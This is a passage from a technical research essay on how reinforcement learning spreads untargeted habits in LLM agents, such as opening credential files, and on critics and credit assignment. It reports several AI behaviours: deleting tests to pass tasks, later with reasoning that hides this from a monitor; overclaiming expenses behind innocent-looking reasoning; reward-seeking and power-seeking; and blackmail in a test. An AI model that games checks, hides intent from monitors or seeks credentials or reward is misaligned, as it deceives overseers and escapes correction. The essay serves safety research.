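An auditor can check how much of such a rise comes from the first turn without labeling any attempt as thorough. The auditor saves a few thousand first turns from before training, along with the output of each command, and has the trained agent write only the second turn after each one. Suppose the trained agent opens the key file in 40% of its own attempts. If it opens the file after 10% of the old first turns, the same rate as before training, the whole rise comes from the way it now starts. If it opens the file after 25% of them, part of the rise comes from a change at turn 2.

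### How shared parameters spread a habit

Training can change the choice at turn 2 even if that choice gets no credit, because the same network weights control many choices. Suppose one adjustable number is added to two logits, one for opening a settings file, which helps the agent fix bugs, and one for opening the key file, which doesn't. At first, the agent opens the settings file 30% of the time and the key file 10% of the time. If training raises the shared number by 1 because opening the settings file is useful, the rates rise to 54% and 23%.

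Nothing in this example brings the probability of opening the key file back down. If opening it made attempts fail more often, those failures would lower the shared number. An incidental action doesn't, on average, raise or lower its own probability, so that probability rises and falls with those of the actions that share its weights.

Huang and colleagues' formula for interference between attempts also applies to attempts at different prompts, so rewards on one software project can change what the agent does in another.

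There is good evidence that training spreads behaviour this way, although most of it comes from settings unlike the key-file example. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial behaviour and found improvements outside the training domains. Because the reward targeted that behaviour directly, this is evidence of generalization rather than of a useless habit spreading alongside a rewarded action. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* discusses the hypothesis that training reinforces internal features along with the outputs they help produce, which would explain this generalization.

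In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini acquires when it learns to imitate example answers, such as confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering out the examples that showed a trait often did surprisingly little to remove it. For some small sets of prompts, taking the answers from a different model removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining examples must have been enough to transmit the traits. Imitation differs from reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that discarding every attempt that shows a habit may not remove the habit.

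### Deriving the Price equation

The Price equation covers both ways a habit can spread. George Price published it in 1970 to track how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population from one generation to the next, and Soubki and colleagues derive it for a training update.

Let s be an attempt's trait score, for example 1 if the agent opens the key file and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before. T is the average trait score, and E is an average over attempts from the old policy. Then

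T_new − T_old

= E[ω · s_new] − E[s_old]

= (E[ω · s_old] − E[s_old]) + E[ω · (s_new − s_old)]

= Cov(ω, s_old) + E[ω · (s_new − s_old)]

The second line holds because weighting the old attempts by ω gives the new policy's average. The third adds and subtracts E[ω · s_old]. The last holds because ω averages 1, which makes the first bracket a covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together.

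The covariance term, called selection, is positive when the update makes attempts with the trait more likely. The other term, transmission, measures how the score of the same attempt changes. It is zero for recorded actions, since a transcript that includes opening the key file still includes it after the update. It can be nonzero for internal features, because changing the weights can change a feature's activity on the same text.

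In the surveying example, ω is 0.8/0.2, or 4, for attempts that begin with a survey, and 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, for the rest. A tenth of the old attempts opened the file, all after a survey, so E[ω · s] is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4. Subtracting the old average of 0.1 gives a covariance of 0.30, which equals the rise from 10% to 40% in the share of attempts that open the file.

Now suppose the agent needs the keys, so training raises the rate of opening the file from 10% to 40%. Then ω is 4 for attempts that open it and 0.67 for those that don't, and the covariance is again 0.30. The equation gives the same result whether opening the file helped or merely accompanied a survey.

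Soubki and colleagues' paper formally defines a hitchhiker very broadly, as any trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target and whose average covariance with ω isn't zero. For a recorded action, the covariances add up to the total change, whatever caused it. The definition therefore includes habits that spread through drift, through clipping or because they lengthened failures, as well as setup actions that really help.

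Geneticists separate these cases by asking how fitness changes with one trait while the others stay constant. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* explains that a regression on several traits at once can estimate this, and that a trait also changes when selection acts on others inherited with it. A regression of passing on both surveying and opening the key file would attribute 20 points to surveying and none to opening the file. But if the auditor hadn't thought to record surveying, the regression would attribute all 18 points to opening the file.

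### Three tests of the accounting

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a table of probabilities rather than a language model. The table had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some actions had a trait that did not affect the reward. The experimenters chose how strongly the trait correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

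The calculated curve matched the observed one because the two are equal by definition for a fixed trait. More usefully, when Soubki and colleagues estimated the covariance from 64 or more samples per update, the final total was within about half a percentage point of the true change.

In this test, the trait and the quality belong to a single action that the policy can't divide. When the two are positively correlated, choosing an action with the trait raises the expected reward, even though the trait itself contributes nothing to that reward. The situation is similar when an agent runs one script that lists a project's files and prints its keys. If the agent lists the files first and then decides whether to open the keys, that decision is a separate choice and gets separate credit.

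In the second test, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, except in the control condition. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and only a correct answer earned a reward.

To test whether the model followed the hints, Soubki and colleagues gave it 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option with how often it chose the same option when the hint suggested another. The difference between the two rates is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

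Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, the effect of changing the hint stayed near zero. The equation's final estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

Following a mostly correct hint increases reward during training, however, so this habit doesn't just accompany good actions. Guessing among four options earns 0.25 on average, while copying a hint that is right half the time earns 0.5. The model could write at most 16 tokens, which left a small model little room to work out a problem like (36 + 22) × 6. Copying became harmful only in the evaluation, where every hint was wrong. The experiment therefore shows a rewarded shortcut carrying over to cases where it fails. The 25% condition is the closest match to an irrelevant habit, because copying earned the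 same as guessing, and the model didn't learn to copy in that condition.

The third test tracked features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base during training on grade-school maths. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to get 32,768 candidates. Before training, they chose the five features with the strongest positive correlation with reward, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost none. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so each feature's activity on a given text stayed fixed and transmission was zero.

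Over 20 updates, the features that had accompanied correct answers generally became more active, and those that had accompanied wrong answers became less active. Uncorrelated features stayed near their starting levels. The correlation between the estimated and measured changes at each update was 0.98, averaged over three runs.

Both numbers in that correlation estimate the same quantity, one by reweighting old answers and the other by sampling new ones, so the correlation doesn't test the equation. A low correlation would have meant that the measurement was too noisy. The more informative finding is that a feature's correlation with reward before training generally predicted which direction the feature moved.

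Even so, the test doesn't establish that the features were irrelevant, because Soubki and colleagues didn't identify what the features represented. The prompt contained worked examples, and a base model often continues the pattern by inventing another question after answering the original one. The scoring took the last marked answer, so a correct response could be marked wrong if the model went on to answer an invented question. Some of the features may have been involved in stopping after the original answer, which would have affected the score.

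### From accounting to causes and forecasts

Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that their equation accounts for changes between checkpoints but doesn't forecast them. Computing ω requires the updated model, so it can only be done after the change. A forecast needs a further assumption about how rewards will change the probabilities.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found a pattern that could provide such an assumption for performance. Across eight models and seven algorithms, one dominant direction in the weight changes accounted for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The weights moved along it almost linearly, so early checkpoints could predict later ones. Untargeted traits may not change as regularly. In Soubki and colleagues' third test, the features levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy kept improving,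 so extrapolating from the first few updates would have overestimated their growth.

The equation also doesn't explain why the update favoured attempts with the trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several training pipelines. Apollo Research presents these measurements as a shared way to test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

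Measuring each pressure separately is more useful to an auditor than computing a single covariance. A developer who knows which pressure is spreading a misaligned trait can change that pressure. Otherwise, the usual option is to subtract a penalty for the trait from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. A penalty for opening the key file would give that action a negative effect of its own, so training could discourage it while still encouraging surveys. But a penalty works only for a trait that someone has already noticed and can detect reliably.

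### Toy models of which habits win

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied a simple policy that chooses among three actions. Two earn the same high reward and the third earns less. The gradient on each action's logit is its probability times its advantage, so the logit of the more probable good action increases faster. Geodesic proved that, with exact gradients, the ratio of that action's probability to the other good action's keeps growing, which strengthens any early preference between the two.

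This is consistent with the result that an irrelevant choice gets no expected push, because the two results assume different kinds of choice. Suppose 15% of attempts survey the project and open the keys, 5% survey it and leave them closed, and 80% do neither. Training then raises surveying from 20% to 80%. If the agent decides about the keys after the survey, the split among surveying attempts stays at three to one, and 60% of all attempts open the keys. If each combination is a single action, as in Geodesic's model, the figure is about 72%. The single-action model also puts a companion action at a disadvantage if it starts out less common than its alternative. If 5% of attempts had surveyed and opened the keys, and 15% had surveyed without opening them, opening would rise to only about 8% in that model, compared with 20% if the agent decided after the survey.

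An agent that writes a plan in its first turn may fall between these cases. If the plan already mentions stored credentials, the agent has partly chosen the survey and the keys together, and a reward for the survey reinforces the whole plan.

Geodesic applies the same model to what goes on inside an AI. In one simulation, an aligned and a misaligned pattern of reasoning produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Both earn the same reward in training, so whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate. Similarly, an agent might open key files because it reads everything or because it specifically tends to collect credentials, and training would reward both tendencies equally as long as they led to the same actions. Geodesic stresses that these simulations don't prove that language models behave this way.

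*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar narrowing. A language model proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model and earned rewards according to how its ideas performed. Two common ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. The average reward rose as they spread, so the model may simply have been learning which ideas were reliable. Its thinking also became shorter, because long thinking tended to accompany complex ideas that ran successfully less often. Thinking for longer may have produced those complex ideas, so it is hard to say that length merely accompanied them.

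*Physics of RL* models how a pattern of reasoning spreads across many training environments, using the example of reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward and acts accordingly. The expected reward in each environment depends on how often the model uses the pattern and how well it does with and without it. Learning in one environment also affects behavior in others. If reward-seeking helps and transfers well but task-specific skills don't, adding environments can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare. According to the paper, the number of environments needed grows as the pattern's starting probability falls, and this relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

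According to the post, the same reasoning applies to power-seeking, or to any pattern that helps in enough of the training environments. An acquisitive action such as opening key files might help in one environment out of ten and spread to the other nine through shared parameters. An auditor who studied one of those nine would correctly find that the action had no effect there, but would miss why it became common.

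The model relies on strong assumptions: every attempt is one of two types, transfer from different environments adds up, and task-specific skill is separate from reward-seeking skill. A commenter also objected that the model ignores the resources each skill requires, although a general strategy might replace local ones simply because it requires fewer.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test of whether a model follows its grader's preferences or someone else's after being taught both. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a small replication attempt with the open model Olmo 3, in which the effect didn't appear. Neither experiment varied the number of environments, which the toy model's main prediction depends on.

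### Reasoning that no longer does anything

Some of these habits may be left over from an earlier stage of training. In 2025, *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argued that much of a model's written reasoning doesn't help it reach its answer, and survives because it once accompanied high rewards. The true effect of writing the reasoning may have been positive under an earlier policy, then fallen to zero as the model learned to produce the answer directly. Such text differs from a key file that never helped.

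The main evidence comes from a model trained to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. It learned the rule but often wrote irrelevant reasoning that never mentioned the rule. When it reasoned first, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When the experimenter, Andy Arditi, forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that didn't ask for reasoning.

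The post attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the reasoning was vestigial, but the numbers support a weaker conclusion. If random guessing would match the rule half the time, the model kept about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The advantage it lost could have depended on the reasoning, even if the text never stated the rule.

A second piece of evidence is that training changed how often the model mentioned particular facts. It generally made the model mention a fact, such as net income, more often if mentioning it had tended to accompany correct answers before training, and less often if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. The post presents this as evidence that training reinforces correlation rather than usefulness, but the same pattern would appear if mentioning a fact affected the answer. For example, if the hidden rule is to approve applicants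 with negative income, a model that mentions income will probably reject them because that is the sensible conclusion. Mentioning income would then cause the model to score lower.

The post also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which the answer to a multiple-choice question was leaked to the model. Training on outcomes made the model slightly more likely to mention the leak in its reasoning, but the rate soon levelled off. This result fits the idea that once a model can use information without writing about it, writing about it brings no extra reward. It doesn't show that the reasoning the model did write was useless.

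A commenter objected that a length penalty would remove most vestigial reasoning if the reward otherwise depended only on the outcome and the tests resembled the training tasks. The post's author agreed that a penalty would probably work, but warned that it might encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. For agents, a penalty on extra turns similarly discourages useless actions, so these are most likely to persist when they carry no penalty. If opening the useless key file lowers the reward by a thirtieth of a point, the expected update is no longer zero and makes opening it less likely. With the idealized step size of 1, about 100 updates on attempts that begin with a survey would cut the rate of opening it from 50% to 31%.

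Feedback on either the agent's reasoning or its commands can also change the other, because the same weights produce both and each command depends on the reasoning before it. Researchers call this feedback spillover. Suppose a developer penalises the agent for opening the key file but never scores its reasoning. Writing about the keys makes the agent more likely to open the file, so that text gets negative credit too, and the agent may stop mentioning the keys before it stops opening the file.

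Penalising a model's reasoning can also leave the action in place. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When rewarded only for the outcome, the model openly wrote that it would delete them. When a monitor also penalised it for saying so, it wrote what looked like a long attempt at the problem, then deleted the tests with only a vague hint that it would. The post speculates that the long attempt was left over from when the model was trying to solve the task. Another commenter trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding larger payments but penalising any explicit plan to lie. The model kept claiming too much, while its written reasoning looked innocent.

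## Using a critic to pass credit back to early actions

When every token shares the episode's score, the credit for opening a file at turn 2 depends partly on luck in turns 3 to 40. PPO (proximal policy optimization) can reduce that noise by using a critic to predict the final score. If the prediction rises when the agent opens the file, training can reward the action immediately, whatever happens later, but inaccurate predictions will make the credit inaccurate too.

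### The one-step error

Let V(sₜ) be the critic's prediction before an action, and V(sₜ₊₁) its prediction after the action and the environment's response. The one-step error is

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, which is zero until the last step. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, but for now it is 1. At the last step no later prediction exists, so the error is the final score minus the last prediction.

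In the version of the key-file example where the agent needs the keys, an accurate critic predicts 0.55 before turn 2. It then predicts 0.70 if the agent opens the file and 0.533 if it doesn't, so the one-step errors are +0.15 and −0.017, which are the true advantages of the two choices. Using a later prediction in place of the final score is called bootstrapping.

### What gamma and lambda do

Relying on a single prediction is risky. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up all the later errors as well, with shrinking weights:

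Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the one-step error counts. At λ = 1, with γ still 1, each later prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and leave

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

The critic is then only a baseline, so a poor one adds noise but no bias. For an action at turn 2, even a good critic is only slightly better than the group mean.

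For values in between, suppose k more actions follow the one being credited. The advantage becomes

Aₜ = λᵏ · R + (later predictions, with total weight 1 − λᵏ) − V(sₜ)

The table gives λᵏ, the direct weight of the final score in the early action's credit. The 38-step column applies to turn 2 of a 40-turn episode if each turn is one step, and the last column applies to a long episode in which each token is a step.

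| λ | 38 steps | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.006 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When this weight is close to zero, a setup action gets credit only if the critic's prediction rises within roughly 1/(1 − λ) steps of the action, which is 20 steps at λ = 0.95.

Gamma has a similar effect on the weights, but it also changes what the critic predicts. Schulman and colleagues point out that λ below 1 biases the credit only if the critic is inaccurate, while γ below 1 biases it even with a perfect critic. With γ = 0.95 per turn, a pass 38 turns away is worth only 0.14 points at turn 2, and the credit for an action there that makes the pass more likely shrinks by the same factor. A useless setup turn that delays success also reduces that discounted value by 5%, so γ mildly penalizes extra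 turns.

### What an accurate critic removes

With λ = 1, as under GRPO, training penalises opening the needed key file whenever the attempt later fails. With λ = 0 and an accurate critic, opening the file receives a credit of +0.15 whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

The critic helps just as much with an incidental action. If the agent never uses the keys, an accurate critic predicts 0.55 both before and after the agent opens the file. Opening the file therefore gets zero credit in every episode, not just on average, so no random updates accumulate into drift.

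With larger values of λ, more of the later luck affects the credit for an early action. Suppose each turn is one step and the luck is spread evenly over turns 3 to 40. At λ = 0.95, the credit at turn 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.24, compared with 0.50 at λ = 1, so drift falls by only about half. If each token is a step, the same λ removes nearly all of the drift, because with turns of 200 tokens the output of the next command has a weight of about 0.00004.

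Schulman and colleagues say the benefit is turning a delayed effect into an immediate one. In their experiments with simulated robots, λ between about 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 gave poor results because the critic's errors biased the updates too much. They consider bias worse than noise because more data can average out noise, but bias can lead to a bad policy no matter how much data is used.

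An error in the critic also tends to repeat. If the critic overrates states where the key file is open by 0.01, then at λ = 0 the action of opening the file gets an extra 0.01 of credit every time, and it becomes more common as if it raised the pass rate by one percentage point. That is about four times the effect needed to match chance drift in the earlier example with 512 attempts per update. A critic can replace random drift with a small, steady push in the wrong direction that lasts until the critic's error is corrected.

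### When the critic hasn't learned what the setup is for

Suppose the agent needs the keys, but the critic hasn't learned that they matter. It predicts 0.55 before and after the agent opens the file, so the one-step error is zero. The prediction rises to 0.70 only at turn 30, when the agent runs the test that requires the keys.

The increase of 0.15 occurs 28 turns after the agent opens the file, the action that made it possible. If each turn is a step and λ is 0.95, opening the file gets 0.24 × 0.15, or about 0.036, a quarter of the credit it should get. If each token is a step and the gap is 5,600 tokens, opening the file gets essentially no credit at λ = 0.95 and 0.0006 at λ = 0.999. Most of the credit goes to running the test and to the steps just before it.

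A few hundred attempts at one task would reveal a 15-point difference in pass rates. But a critic for a general agent has to predict that difference across thousands of projects, where the files have different names and the keys often don't matter. It also has to update its estimates as the agent gets better at using what it acquires. Until it does, acquisitive actions whose benefit comes late, including useful ones, will get too little credit.

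### When the critic can't see the agent's plan

The opposite failure is to reward a useless action. In the surveying example, a survey raises the agent's chance of passing to 60%, and the agent opens the key file only after a survey. A critic that reads the whole episode predicts a 60% chance both before and after the agent opens the file, so opening it gets no credit.

Now suppose the critic's input leaves out the survey and the plan behind it. Before turn 2, the critic predicts the overall average, 0.44. If the agent opens the file, the prediction rises to 0.60 because the file indicates that this is one of the better attempts, so the useless action gets a credit of +0.16. If the agent leaves the file closed, the prediction falls to 0.42, a credit of −0.02. The gap between the two credits is the same misleading 18 points that an auditor gets by comparing pass rates.

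The survey gets no one-step credit for the improvement it caused, because the prediction didn't change until the file was opened. So bootstrapping can again credit actions that merely accompany success instead of those that cause it, an error the whole-episode score avoids on average. At λ = 1 the same critic would be harmless, since an average of 0.44 is a valid baseline for both choices. If the critic's prediction doesn't change again until the final score, about 86% of the false credit remains at λ = 0.95 per turn, and about 32% at λ = 0.99.

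More training on the same input wouldn't help, because 0.60 is the correct average for attempts in which the file is open. Giving the critic the full text may not fix the problem either. The critic may learn the obvious cue, an opened key file, long before it learns to recognise a careful plan, and until then it makes the same mistake. Zhang therefore classes critics as predictive proxies, not measures of causal credit, unless someone has calibrated them against what happens when the agent continues from the same state.

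### Setting lambda for long episodes

Early PPO training for language models took λ = 0.95 from robotics and video games, where rewards arrive throughout the episode. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that this setting failed on competition maths, where a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model writes thousands of tokens before it gets a score. Answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

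They traced part of the failure to how the critic was initialised. Developers often started it from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers and gives unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rose as the answer grew, so every token looked like progress, and early tokens got the largest advantages. A bonus that depends only on position is the same for every choice at that position, so it shouldn't favour one setup action over another. The exception is the choice between continuing and stopping, because only continuing leads to another position.

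The other cause was the critic's training target. With λ = 0.95, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for the next 20 or so tokens. Each update therefore passes information about the final score back only a short distance, unless the critic generalises from one position to another.

The VC-PPO method first trains the critic on final scores from a fixed policy. During reinforcement learning, it sets λ to 1 for the critic's targets and to about 0.95 for the policy's advantages. In shorter-context tests, accuracy on AIME problems was 5.6% with ordinary PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO. With the critic's λ held at 1, accuracy was 41.3% when the policy's λ was 0.95, 41.9% when it was 0.99 and 29.4% when it was 1. In this setting, then, bootstrapping helped more by reducing noise than it hurt by adding bias.

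Yuan and colleagues also argue that using any value function adds no further bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation removes only the baseline V(sₜ), but the later value predictions stay in the formula, and they gave the useless key file +0.16.

A fixed λ also treats short and long answers differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, set it by the length l instead:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

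With α = 0.05, the window 1/(1 − λ) is always 5% of the answer's length. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 45 without the length rule, 33 without separate values of λ and 11 without pretraining the critic.

Whether the rule restores credit to early tokens depends on α. With α = 0.05, the final score reaches the first token with a weight of about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, regardless of sequence length. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same value for an agent that operates graphical interfaces, so credit for its first actions has to come through the critic.

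*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SAO, a method that was part of the agent training for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. SAO uses α = 1.5, which gives the first token a direct weight of about 0.51. An auditor who knows only that a developer used "length-adaptive" λ therefore can't tell whether early actions got about half of their credit from the critic or all of it.

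### One prediction per token or per turn

A token-level critic makes a prediction before every token the agent writes, so in principle it can credit the few tokens in which the agent chose to open the file instead of the whole turn. Command output complicates this because the agent didn't write it. Hou and colleagues skip the output tokens, so any change in the prediction caused by the output is credited to the last token of the command. The tokens that named the file get a share that depends on λ and their distance from that last token.

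A turn-level critic makes one prediction before each response, and all the tokens in the response share the resulting advantage. A 10,000-token episode then has perhaps 40 steps, so λ can be below 1 without cutting early turns off from the final score. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that token-level PPO needed γ and λ fixed at 1 to train stably, while γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well per turn. They tested these values on an online-shopping task with about ten turns, where the final score has a weight of about 0.35 in the first turn's advantage. For turn 2 of a 40-turn episode, the weight would be about 0.01, so these values may not suit longer tasks.

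On that shopping task, the turn-level version beat the token-level one slightly, for example by 0.75 to 0.73 in average reward with a 3-billion-parameter model. The gap was larger on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a bad early move can be impossible to undo. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.74 with turn-level predictions and 2.90 with token-level ones, while GRPO training crashed. But Li and colleagues also clipped whole responses instead of single tokens, so the predictions may not explain the whole difference.

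*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two levels on more tasks and added a method that combines them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban and a 7-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks.

| Task | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reward only at the end | 28.7 | 35.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
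| Sokoban, frequent rewards | 60.9 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 |

The combined method, VETTA, uses the turn-level advantage to set the average credit for a response, then raises or lowers individual tokens' credit around that average. With the paper's settings, the final score cancels out of the token adjustment, so credit differences within a response depend only on differences between the critic's predictions.

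Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, instead take a weighted average of the two advantages. They give the same argument for mixing the levels, which is that the turn-level part keeps the reward from fading over long reasoning and the token-level part distinguishes between tokens. Their agents, which work from images, completed 91% of tasks on average across five environments, about 10% better than agents trained with other methods.

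Hou and colleagues got the opposite result on maths problems that the model solved with Python. After 400 updates, the model trained with a token-level critic scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, against 87.3% and 85.8% with two turn-level versions. Long reasoning within each turn may favour token-level credit. But both turn-level versions also had a handicap. They computed a turn's value from predictions made while the agent was writing its response, and one used only the prediction at the last token. Those predictions can already reflect the agent's choice to open the key file, so subtracting them as the baseline removes the credit for that choice. Turn-PPO and VETTA avoid this by predicting the turn's value before the response begins.

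The evidence favours turn-level credit for agents that write short responses over many turns, but the margin isn't reliable. In one set of shopping experiments, Chen and colleagues changed only the credit and kept the clipping rule fixed. Turn-level credit scored 68.0% against 44.8% when the critic learned one kind of prediction, but 59.8% against 67.4% when it learned both kinds. The error bars in their main results come from repeated evaluations of one trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. None of these comparisons tracked a setup action.

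PPO implementations differ in how far back they pass credit. Chen and colleagues describe a common baseline that copies the episode's score to the end of every response and computes advantages within each response separately. In that version, the critic's predictions at turn 3 don't affect the advantages at turn 2, so a short setup command gets its credit from the final score, much as it does under GRPO.

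### What a critic costs

A separate critic of the same size as the agent roughly doubles the memory needed for training. The critic also has to learn quickly enough to keep up with changes in the agent's policy. Li and colleagues needed a learning rate 5 to 10 times higher for the critic than for the policy, and small changes to either rate could make training fail. Hou and colleagues update the critic twice for every policy update. With only one critic update, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 95.0%.

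With a critic, training no longer needs several attempts at the same task to form a baseline. This helps when attempts vary greatly in length, because a group isn't complete until its slowest attempt finishes. Hou and colleagues trained a model with one attempt per task, and it solved 29.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same clipping method and batch size.

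Chen and colleagues reduced the time spent on the critic by 87% on household tasks and 91% on shopping by keeping only the first 2 of its 28 layers. The agents completed more tasks than with the full-size critic. This is good evidence that a small critic can be used to train a capable agent, but a higher success rate doesn't show that each action got the right credit. A two-layer critic may be able to detect that a key file was opened without being able to infer what a plan implies, and that combination led to the useless action being rewarded in the surveying example.

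## Measuring how accurate the critic is

A critic can credit a useless setup action or fail to credit a useful one. An auditor can check for both errors by measuring how often the agent succeeds from a given state and comparing that rate with the critic's prediction.

### Sampling the value of a state

The measurement has four steps:

1. Save a state from a recorded attempt.
2. Let the current policy continue from that state to the end K times, with the same sampling settings as in training.
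3. Average the K final scores. This average is the Monte Carlo value of the state.
4. Subtract it from the critic's prediction for the same state.

To return to an earlier point in a written answer, the auditor only has to save the text up to that point and feed it back to the model. For an agent, the auditor must also restore the files and programs the agent was working on.

For a pass-or-fail score, the standard error of the Monte Carlo value is √(V(1 − V)/K), where V is the true chance of success. With K = 16 and V = 0.5, this is 0.125, so a critic that predicts 0.60 when the sample average is 0.50 may well be right. This noise also makes every critic look less accurate than it is, because the average squared gap between the prediction and the sample average equals the critic's squared error plus V(1 − V)/K. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting V(1 − V)/K.

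*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) runs more continuations from states whose value estimates are noisier. It starts with 128 and adds 64 at a time until the 95% confidence interval is within 0.04 on either side of the estimate or the total reaches 256. The first 128 are enough when success is nearly impossible or nearly certain. A state with a value of 0.5 uses all 256 and still has a margin of about 0.06.

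Credit depends on the change in value between two states, which is harder to measure than a single value. Both values are noisy, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of one value. The change is also usually much smaller than either value. The table gives standard errors for values near 0.5.

| Continuations per state | Error of one value | Error of a change |
|---|---|---|
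| 16 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 20,000 | 0.0035 | 0.005 |

When the agent needs the keys, opening the file raises the value from 0.55 to 0.70. With 16 continuations per state, that rise of 0.15 is smaller than its standard error. The auditor needs about 82 continuations per state for the rise to be twice its standard error, and about 20,000 for a rise of one percentage point.

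### Why explained variance can look good

Most developers rely on a cheaper number, which needs no extra sampling. Explained variance compares the critic's predictions with the final scores that the training attempts received:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Here R is the final score and V is the critic's prediction. A value of 1 means the critic predicts every outcome, and 0 means it does no better than a constant.

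Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent reads a settings file in half of its attempts. Reading it raises the pass rate from 85% to 95% on easy tasks and from 5% to 15% on hard ones. One critic has learned only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, so it predicts 0.90 or 0.10 whatever the agent does. Its explained variance is 0.64, and a perfect critic's is 0.65. The two critics therefore look almost the same in the training log, even though the first gives no one-step credit for reading the file.

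Replacing the final scores with Monte Carlo values doesn't solve the problem. The critic that ignores the file would then have an explained variance of about 0.98, because differences between tasks still account for most of the variance. Pooling all positions in the episode can also hide errors, since the outcome is often obvious by the last few turns. The auditor should therefore subtract each task's average score, then calculate explained variance separately for each turn.

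Comparisons of explained variance between training runs can also mislead. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found higher explained variance with its own method than with ordinary PPO, although both trained the critic on the same kind of target. The paper warns that each policy generates its own attempts, so one policy's attempts may be easier to predict than the other's.

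Explained variance is still useful as a warning sign. If it is negative, subtracting the critic's prediction adds noise compared with subtracting a constant. *EVPO* (2026) found that its sign reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training. A higher threshold may apply when the critic has to divide credit within an attempt. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained models to use tools, found that assigning credit to separate segments of an attempt worked better than assigning it to the whole attempt only once explained variance on held-out attempts passed about 0.60. But this threshold was observed in one setup, and the critic in the example above would pass it while ignoring the agent's actions.

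### What VinePPO found

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) carried out the first detailed test of critics for language-model reasoning. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on competition problems from MATH and grade-school problems from GSM8K. They estimated the true value at each reasoning step by sampling 256 continuations.

On MATH, the larger model's critic often predicted high values for states with almost no chance of success and low values for promising states. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value started low and reached only about 65%. Yet the critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic.

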